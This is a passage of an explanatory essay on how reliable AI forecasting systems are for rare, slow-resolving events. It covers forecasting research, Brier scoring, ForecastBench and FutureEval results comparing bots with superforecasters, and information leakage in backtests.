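# Should decision makers rely on AI forecasters where outcomes are slow, rare and hard to predict?

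## What makes a domain hard to forecast, and how forecasts are scored

An AI forecaster is a system built on a language model that gives probabilities for future events. Most of these systems give the model a search tool, run it several times on the same question and combine the answers. If a user asks whether a central bank will raise its interest rate in March, the system might return a probability of 35%, usually with some written reasoning. The question resolves when the outcome is known, and someone can then score the forecast against it.

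By July 2026 the best AI forecasters had matched superforecasters (people selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) on questions that resolve within weeks or months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Governments, investors and aid agencies also want probabilities for slow and rare outcomes, such as wars, coups, financial crises and the effects of policies. Whether skill carries over to these outcomes depends on both the forecaster and the field, and psychologists had written extensively about the role of the field before language models existed.

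### Low-validity domains

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out two conditions under which a professional's judgement deserves trust. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Kahneman had documented errors of intuition, Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good, and both had expected to disagree. A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions. A trader with a hunch about a share lacks valid cues, because the share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

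A domain can be valid in this sense and still be very uncertain. Poker players lose hands they played well, but the better player wins more over time, so there is something to learn.

A low-validity domain is a field where the available cues predict outcomes weakly, or where feedback comes too slowly or too rarely for anyone to learn from it. Kahneman and Klein treat these two problems separately, but they look much the same to the person who receives the forecast, because both produce confident numbers with little evidence to support them. Their extreme example is long-term forecasting of political events, which they called, to a good approximation, a "zero-validity environment".

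They also observed that experts are usually skilled at only some parts of their work. An intelligence analyst may get ample feedback on short-term forecasts about a country but only sparse, delayed and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones, and then become confident in the long-term forecasts because the short-term ones went well. Someone buying AI forecasts can make the same mistake by trusting a system's long-term forecasts because its short-term ones were accurate.

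The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a related distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and links each outcome to the judgement that preceded it. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, poor or misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells Hogarth's original example of an early twentieth-century New York physician famous for detecting typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His forecasts always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

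In their 2015 paper, Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they predict, and call an environment wicked when the two differ systematically. Some cases may be missing from the record, as when a firm sees the job performance only of the applicants it hired. The population may have changed without anyone noticing, or the forecaster's own actions may have shaped the outcomes. They add that a larger sample might not help with such mismatches. The same caution applies to language models, which are trained on a vast sample of past text.

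### What Tetlock found about experts

The best-known evidence on political forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Its first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, explains why he wanted numbers. Partisans who get a forecast wrong can nearly always defend themselves with a claim about what would have happened otherwise, or say that they made the right mistake. So Tetlock ran a project for almost 20 years that asked for forecasts he could score. Participants spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

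*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes a study in which some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. On average, they did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that extrapolated the present. The better forecasters differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their credentials or access to classified information. The better group, whom Tetlock called foxes, drew on many sources and tools and were comfortable saying "maybe". The worse group, the hedgehogs, applied one big idea everywhere, liked the words "certain" and "impossible", and did worse than random guessing.

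The economist Bryan Caplan objected that comparing the experts with random guessing was unfair to them, because the questions were difficult and the answer options already excluded absurd outcomes, such as a million per cent growth in GDP, that a random guesser might otherwise have chosen. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, agrees but argues that simple extrapolation, against which the experts also did badly, is the fairer comparison.

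Gardner and Tetlock also report that formal statistical models beat everyone in the study, including the foxes. The models could not have done so if the questions had contained no regularities, so weak regularities existed and people used them badly. Kahneman and Klein therefore go a little too far when they infer from the experts' consistent failure that large-scale history must be too complex to forecast far ahead.

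Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Statistical methods are more likely than people to find weak cues, and they apply them the same way every time. But building a formula requires a body of similar cases, an outcome that can be measured reliably, confidence in the list of variables, and conditions that will not soon change. Loan defaults meet these requirements, but coups meet them poorly.

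A language model can forecast from news and argument, without needing tables of data. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) calls this judgmental forecasting, in contrast to statistical forecasting, which uses such tables. It gives the example of a property next to a building that has begun to tilt. A statistical model of house prices has no column for the tilt, but anyone who reads the news article can see that the price will probably fall. This flexibility also removes a safeguard, because an AI forecaster will give an answer even when a statistician with only eleven relevant cases may decline to fit a model.

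### A rain forecast and a coup forecast

The table compares a forecast in a field that is easy to forecast with one in a field that is hard. The coup column assumes, for illustration, that coups occur in 2% of country-years.

| | Rain in one city tomorrow | A coup in one country this year |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable cases | Thousands of past days at the same weather station | About four coups a year among 200 countries, each in a different political setting |
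| Delay before the outcome | One day | Up to a year, since "no coup" becomes final only on the last day |
| Stability of the process | The physics stays the same and the seasons repeat | Armies, constitutions and foreign backers change, so old cases lose relevance |
| Effect of the forecast on the outcome | None | A warning may prompt a purge, deter plotters or embolden them |

Domains are also harder to forecast when the warning signs are weak. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that his analysts had known about the forces that could produce unrest. Gardner and Tetlock point out that those forces had been present for years, even decades. A warning sign that is also present in quiet years is little help in predicting when a revolution will happen.

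The difficulty in the last row of the table also makes scores misleading. Suppose a president reads a 30% coup forecast, dismisses the officers involved and survives the year. The forecast may have been excellent, but it will still count against the forecaster. The opposite happened with the typhoid doctor, whose forecasts earned credit for outcomes he had caused.

Difficulty varies within both weather and politics. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) put the limit of useful weather forecasting at about a week. Many political questions are closer in difficulty to forecasting routine rain, such as whether a parliament will pass a scheduled budget next Tuesday. It makes more sense to ask how hard a particular question is at a particular horizon than to call all of politics unpredictable.

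### How an AI forecaster works

Designs differ, but most follow a similar sequence. Take the question "Will the government of country X fall to a coup before 31 December?"

Some systems begin by splitting the forecasting question into smaller ones. Cassi AI's system, which led the ForecastBench leaderboard in July 2026, generates sub-questions and search queries from the original question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For a question about a coup, the sub-questions might be whether the president has recently dismissed senior officers, whether soldiers have gone unpaid, or when the next election is due.

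The systems then search for news, because a model's training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Cassi's system retrieves articles and filters them for relevance and recency. In the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, each agent (a copy of the language model that chooses its own next step) decides what to look up based on what it has already found. On ForecastBench questions, this adaptive search reduced the average error score from 0.123 to 0.114. A weaker, fixed search procedure barely helped.

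The system also needs a base rate, meaning how often an event of this kind has happened in comparable past cases. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the model a base rate for questions drawn from datasets, and provides tools for looking up financial and economic series. For one source of statistical questions, it uses a nearest-neighbour method on the data instead of the language model. Comparable cases are harder to choose for a coup. Country X could be compared with all countries, with poor countries, or with countries that had a coup in the past five years, and each choice gives a different starting number. Alur and colleagues list fixation on a wrong base rate among the reasons single runs go wrong.

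Errors also come from missed news and randomness in the model's output. Kahneman and Klein credited much of the advantage of algorithms to consistency, which a single run of a language model lacks. Developers therefore run the model several times or use several models. The 2026 system above uses five runs. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes the AIA Forecaster as using ten searching agents, and xAI's Grok system as taking the simple average of eight independent forecasts.

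Alur and colleagues found that a simple average of the forecasts from several runs was hard to beat. When they asked a language model to read all the forecasts and settle on a final number, accuracy got worse because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor agent with a narrower job did work. It found where the runs disagreed, then searched further to check the disputed facts or look up a base rate.

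When events are rare, the method used to average forecasts can make a large difference. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* averages the forecasts from separate runs in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If one run gives a coup 1% and another 20%, the ordinary average is 10.5% and the log-odds average is 4.8%. The designers' choice of formula roughly halves the forecast in this case, which a reader can't tell from the final figure alone.

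Many systems finish with a statistical correction. Language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% may come out at 60%. Alur and colleagues correct for this with Platt scaling, which pushes forecasts away from the middle along an S-shaped curve. The size of the push is estimated from questions that have already resolved. If few questions about coups have resolved, the estimate must rely mostly on other subjects. The correction can also sharply reduce low forecasts. Multiplying log-odds by 1.5, for instance, would move a 60% forecast only to 65% but cut a 5% forecast to 1.2%. That cut is appropriate if the model overstates small risks in this field, but otherwise the corrected forecast greatly understates the danger.

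### The Brier score and the Brier Index

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes as the score of an uninformed forecast.

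Squaring the error gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who states 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Stating 100% or 60% would raise the expected score to 0.20, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Squared probabilities mean little to most readers, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index, which ForecastBench now publishes as its main measure:

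Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A higher index is better. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. A forecaster who gave 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that did not would score 70. The index is not the percentage of answers that were right. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that did not would be on the correct side every time but score 51. ForecastBench adjusts the underlying Brier score for question difficulty before converting it to the index.

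The index's designers acknowledged in March 2026 that taking the square root means it is no longer strictly proper. On a single question, someone who believes 70% would get the best expected score by stating 100%. The distortion is small with ten independent questions and smaller still with hundreds, so it hardly affects a large benchmark. An agency scoring three or four coup forecasts should use the plain Brier score.

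### Calibration, discrimination and baselines

A Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of the events given a 20% probability should happen. According to Gardner and Tetlock, weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals studied. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who always gives the base rate can be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination.

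The arithmetic that separates them, used for example in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), starts by sorting forecasts into groups with similar stated probabilities:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability forecast for each group of events and how often those events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the questions and not on the forecaster.

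Coups occur in 2% of country-years. A forecaster who knows only this figure would give a 2% chance for every country every year. The Brier score would be 0.98² = 0.9604 in the 2% of cases with a coup and 0.02² = 0.0004 in the other 98%, for an average of 0.0196. Without any difficulty adjustment, that gives a Brier Index of 86, even though the forecaster cannot tell which countries are more likely to have a coup.

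For comparison, the table includes other imaginary forecasters on the same questions. The one in the fourth row has real skill, correctly assigning an 11% risk to a tenth of country-years and a 1% risk to the rest.

| Forecast | Brier score | Brier Index, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.2500 | 50.0 |
| Always 0% | 0.0200 | 85.9 |
| Always 2% | 0.0196 | 86.0 |
| 11% for the riskiest tenth, 1% for the rest | 0.0187 | 86.3 |
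| Perfect foresight | 0 | 100.0 |

A forecaster who always gives coups a zero chance loses a tenth of an index point. A skilled forecaster gains three tenths of a point for a forecast in which the riskiest tenth of cases contains 55% of all coups, information that would be very valuable to an embassy or an aid agency deciding where to prepare. So on rare events, a forecaster can score highly without knowing anything useful, and a small difference in scores can reflect knowledge worth paying for.

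A score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple forecast that the AI forecaster must beat to be worth using. For coups, the obvious baseline is the base rate. For other questions, it might be the price on a prediction market or the rule "no change from last year", which beat Tetlock's experts. A baseline of 50% is nearly useless for rare events because almost anyone can beat it.

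A forecaster who knows only the base rate will also score very differently on different question sets. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 29.2% of the questions resolved "yes". Forecasting 29.2% for every question would give a Brier score of 0.207 and an unadjusted index of about 55, some 31 points lower than the same method scores on coups. Real systems' scores also vary between question sets, but less. The AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on one set of ForecastBench questions and 0.126 on a set that its developers drew from active prediction markets in politics, economics and technology, which they considered harder.

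Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, notes that it is easier to forecast whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty so that forecasters who faced different questions can be compared on one scale. But the comparison covers a broad mixture of questions, and someone worried about coups needs to know a forecaster's record on coups. Breaking scores down into calibration and discrimination has a similar limit. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that this breakdown suits repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain, and does not carry over readily to tournaments that mix topics and time horizons. Even if a system's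 5% forecasts come true 5% of the time across sport, share prices and elections, its 5% forecasts for coups may all be wrong by a factor of three.

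## How accurate AI forecasters are on questions that resolve within months

Early claims that AI had caught up with skilled forecasters came mostly from tests on past events. In *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the forecasting platform Metaculus said it did not trust those results as proof that any system equals a superforecaster. It called for live tests, in which forecasters record their probabilities before the outcome occurs. Two live tests now compare AI forecasters with very good human ones. ForecastBench has many more questions, but its human forecasts date from 2024. In Metaculus' own test, FutureEval, people and AI systems answer the questions at the same time.

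### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI forecasters 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks and scores their forecasts as the questions resolve. Half are dataset questions and half are market questions, and each half counts equally towards the overall score (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

Software generates the dataset questions from templates and public records, such as economic statistics, share prices, counts of conflict events and Wikipedia pages. One question from September 2025 was whether the number of riots in the Philippines over a 30-day period would exceed the past year's average. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end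 of September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often call for judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly require looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do quickly, even when the work is repetitive.

The human scores come from a single session on 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters made forecasts, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data. AI systems that enter today answer different questions, so the Institute adjusts scores for question difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's squared error. If the forecaster's squared error is 0.07 and the market price's is 0.09, the adjusted score is −0.02. For dataset questions, a statistical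 model uses all forecasters' scores to separate each question's difficulty from each forecaster's skill.

In 2024 the superforecasters ranked first and the general public's median forecast ranked second, ahead of every language model. By October 2025 the public had dropped to 22nd, although the models competing with it could see market prices. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, still trailed the superforecasters, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend linearly and expected AI to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

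AI forecasters matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, a little earlier than expected. In July, the Institute announced that it could not statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters overall. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is somewhat stronger but still weak evidence that those systems trail the superforecasters.

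Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Three months earlier, the superforecasters had led the best AI entrant on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

In FutureEval, Metaculus runs a tournament for AI forecasters, which it calls bots, and gives a random sample of the questions to ten of its Pro Forecasters. Metaculus selected the Pros for their excellent records on the platform and their clear explanations of their reasoning. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots faced 297 scored questions and the Pros answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether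 OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before mid-March. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said.

Metaculus formed a bot team by ranking the bots on the questions the Pros had not answered, then combining the forecasts of the top ten, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If it had ranked them on the 99 questions shared with the Pros instead, some bots would have made the team through luck on those questions, and the team would have looked better than it was.

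The score for each yes-or-no question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 60% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 49%, the bots would score about −20.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
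|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −6.5 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

The bots made no clear progress over the first four seasons, then almost caught up with the Pros. The intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 do not overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to luck with the questions. By spring, the average gap was equivalent to the bots giving about 59.3% to events that the Pros gave 60%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points in the summer season, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935.

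These scores belong to a team of ten good bots, and someone who buys a single system may get less accurate forecasts. In spring, the top-ranked bot on its own scored −4.51 against the Pros. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help either, because the weaker ones pull the median away from the better forecasts. In summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the best ten had been in 2024.

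Individual rankings also favour people a little more than the team result does. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring. Four did in summer, when Pros took six of the top ten places. According to the Metaculus analysis of the spring season, the Pro team gave the better forecast on 64% of questions, but the bots nearly made up the difference because many of their wins were by larger margins.

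The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July blog post on Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters on Metaculus then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. On 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes led and bots held five of the top ten places, de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans in the Cup.

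With only fifty questions, luck can strongly affect the Cup placings. Few of the ten humans and bots who did best in spring were near the top again midway through summer, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to about 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the placings to exhibition results and does not conclude from them that AI forecasters are as good as human ones. The Cup confirms that bots can compete with very good human forecasters, which was not true a year earlier, but FutureEval measures the gap between them much better.

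### Why finding no difference does not prove equality

A p-value of 0.935 means that if bots and Pros were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would occur about 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equally good. The observed gap would also be fairly ordinary if either group were really two points better, because a test with few questions will usually fail to find a difference even if there is one.

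In the last quarter of 2024, the bots in FutureEval scored −8.9. The Pros' lead was not statistically significant, because the confidence interval just included zero. That did not show that the bots had matched the Pros, who won clearly in each of the next two seasons.

The confidence interval is more useful than the p-value. The spring interval ran from a bot deficit of nearly five points to a bot lead of more than two, and Metaculus says that this result "should not be confused with a tie". The summer estimate is closer to zero but less precise, since its p-value implies a margin of about six points either way, compared with 3.6 in spring. The summer result is therefore no stronger as evidence of equality.

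Detecting small gaps in score takes many questions. In spring, scores varied so much from question to question that, if the true gap were 1.25 points, it would take about 800 shared questions for a typical 95% interval to exclude zero. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take nearly three years, and the bots would change several times in the meantime.

Someone deciding whether to use an AI forecaster can set in advance the largest gap they would tolerate and check whether the whole interval falls within it. They may not need to know whether the gap is exactly zero. Even at the unfavourable end of the spring interval, the bot team would on average have given about 57% where the Pros gave 60%, a difference that would change few decisions. For a mixture of questions like those in FutureEval, the evidence that the bot team is close enough to the Pros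 for most purposes is much stronger than the evidence that the two are equally accurate.

ForecastBench also tests so many systems that the one with the best score was probably lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its skill. Dominus counted 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to analyse. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." This problem is less serious when several independent developers reach about the same level, as they had by July, and FutureEval mostly avoids it by using separate questions to choose its bot team.

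### The dispute over the 2024 superforecasters

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and businesses, is the most persistent critic of ForecastBench's parity claim. A week after the July announcement, it objected in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares constantly improving AI systems with people who stopped competing two years ago. It added that those people worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters normally work. Good Judgment's earlier critique says that about eight people answered each question, under severe time pressure, whereas even its most basic paid project uses 16 or more.

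The Forecasting Research Institute also has an interest, since it runs the benchmark and benefits from attention to it. But it had already conceded the main facts in its July announcement. It said that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also said that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead. The two organisations disagree mainly about how much these admissions weaken the finding.

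The adjustment for differences in questions seems to work reasonably well. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had drawn an unusually favourable or unfavourable mix of market questions, and correcting for the mix changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The small number of questions is a bigger concern. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, and those 57 count as much as their 521 dataset questions. The 95% interval for their adjusted market score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, and the score of Cassi's system, −0.0220, falls well within it. A few surprising outcomes in 2024 or 2025 could have changed the ranking.

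Good Judgment is right that teamwork helps people, citing randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently did better than individuals. The 2024 session therefore probably understates what superforecasters can do. The lack of updating matters less when comparing accuracy, because an AI forecaster also gets only one attempt at each market question, but it would matter to a client who pays for weekly updates.

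A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the benchmark compared one language model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. This objection was fair for GPT-4.5 in 2025, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

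FutureEval is the best available check on these objections, because its Pros make new forecasts each season, have three days and can talk to each other. The bot team still came within about a point of them in both 2026 seasons. In July Good Judgment cited Metaculus' finding that Pros had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was fairly accurate for the contests up to mid-2025, but not for the two since. Good Judgment also says language models have not equalled its superforecasters in its client work, but it acknowledges that the sample is small and gives no scores. Metaculus also has a commercial interest, since it lists Pro Forecasters among the services on its website, where it published its spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

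The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and in October Harford reported that it was gathering more human forecasts. No results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects little from the new round if it follows the old format. It would prefer a continuing contest with updates, several time horizons and questions from decision makers. A new round in the old format would still remove the two-year gap, but not the lack of teamwork.

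Good Judgment also says that many so-called market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that many AI systems' forecasts resemble the market prices they were shown. The complaint about question choice matters most to an agency worried about a coup, and a larger or more recent group of superforecasters would not address it.

### What a score of 69 means

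Harford reports that by September 2026 the superforecasters scored 68.9 on the Brier Index, where perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. The best AI forecasters scored 68.8, ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. The best AI forecasters are therefore about as accurate as the best people, but both score closer to 50 than to 100, which still leaves a lot of doubt about most questions.

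The overall score is a plain average of two quite different scores, one for market questions and one for dataset questions. In August the superforecasters scored 75.6 on market questions and about 69 overall, which implies about 62 on dataset questions, many of which ask whether a share price or an economic series will rise. Market questions are easier to score well on, partly because the answer is often nearly settled. Dominus found that half of them had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

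The index also drifts as new questions are added. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although nobody had changed a forecast. The new questions were harder for the markets to predict, and the index depends on the average difficulty of the whole pool. The fall therefore does not mean that superforecasters got worse. The index is useful for comparing two forecasters on the same day, but not for comparing today's scores with last spring's.

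### Whether people are already near the limit

If the best people and the best AI forecasters both score 69, they may have reached the limit of what anyone can predict. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made roughly this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argued that these events have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to it.

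The Brier score shows what this would look like. Suppose that, given all the available evidence, an event has a probability p, and a forecaster states q. The expected score is:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) part reflects the event's own uncertainty, so only (q − p)² depends on the forecaster. If a government has a 30% chance of losing a vote, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 40% can expect 0.22. An error of ten percentage points therefore raises the expected score by only 0.01. If trained forecasters are already usually within ten points of the true probability, a better system can improve on their scores very little.

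But an event's probability, p, depends on the evidence a forecaster has, and some forecasters have more than others. De Neufville describes a Preseen agent that read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He says that an AI forecaster can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. An event that looked 30% likely may be 5% or 90% likely to someone who has read the documents. Some of what looks random to a human team with three days may therefore be predictable from material the team has not read. De Neufville also notes that AI agents still fail to open many web pages that people can read, a flaw that developers should be able to fix.

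Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval shows AI meaningfully ahead of trained humans, and FutureEval's Pros are the kind of team Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But this is weak support for their explanation, because a season or two of results is too little to tell whether AI forecasters have stopped at the human level or are about to pass it. Wilson found no significant change in the bot team's score between spring and summer (p = 0.784), but the margins are so wide that the score could have plateaued or could still be improving by several points.

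Both tests also mix geopolitics with share prices, technology and sport, and neither has a published comparison for geopolitics alone. Metaculus broke down the spring results by type of question and found that bots were ahead by 3.47 points on numeric questions and behind by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions, but it warned that the samples were small. Astral Codex Ten guessed in July that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better at everything else. If that guess is right, AI could pull ahead on the overall score while the prediction about geopolitics remained true.

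A proper test would use only geopolitical questions, with new human teams each season, and would run long enough to show whether the bots keep improving relative to people. Astral Codex Ten expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. It would help to define "meaningfully" better beforehand. Human and AI performance will also be hard to separate because top forecasters already use AI for research. If a person with an AI assistant matched an AI forecaster, that would be little evidence of the limits of human judgement. For now, it seems reasonable to treat the ceiling on accuracy as an open question and to plan on AI forecasters being about as good as the best people at this kind of work.

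### Questions these tests leave out

Almost all of the evidence above comes from questions with short horizons. Every question in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment pointed out in April that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. For example, its question about whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030 may not count toward any forecaster's accuracy score for years.

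Agreement between forecasters does not show that they are accurate. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One said 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording. These forecasts are similar, but all three might share the same mistake, and the outcome will not be known until 2040.

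ForecastBench also accepts only yes-or-no questions, though the Institute has announced questions that ask for a range of values. Most of Good Judgment's clients want probabilities for several outcomes or for a range of quantities, and the reasoning behind them. FutureEval includes numeric and multiple-choice questions, but the Pros answered only nine multiple-choice questions in spring, too few to learn much from.

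The main comparison in each test leaves out conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if a certain party wins, and forecasts of what a policy would cause. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. He added that experts he had spoken to still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and that a new benchmark was months away.

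Forecasters with a good general record may also do poorly in a field that is changing quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in AI itself and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had. Alexander says that top AI forecasters made the same mistake as the human ones. Despite their excellent scores on ordinary questions, in summer 2026 both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year, and AI did solve one.

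Finally, forecasters in both tests were given finished questions. An official worried about a neighbouring country first has to decide what to ask, over what period, and what would count as a yes. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on data that did not exist, had ambiguous resolution criteria and missed the political context that would have made the answers useful.

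## Testing on past events without leaking the answer

A backtest avoids the long wait of a live test. The tester picks past events, asks the forecaster to answer as if it were still an earlier date, and scores every answer the same day. Builders use backtests to compare designs quickly. Buyers want them because they can cover rare events. Only about four coups happen in a year, but a backtest of 200 countries over 20 years would include about 80.

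A backtest is fair only if the forecaster has no information from after the forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes three main ways such information leaks in: through the model's training text, its search results and the choice of questions. The paper gives examples of each from published tests but does not prove that leakage produced the published results.

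### Outcomes in the training text

On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose roughly 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date. They asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, and allowed the answer "unknown". The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If this model read the loan announcement in a backtest and predicted a rise, its correct answer would be almost no evidence that it can interpret news.

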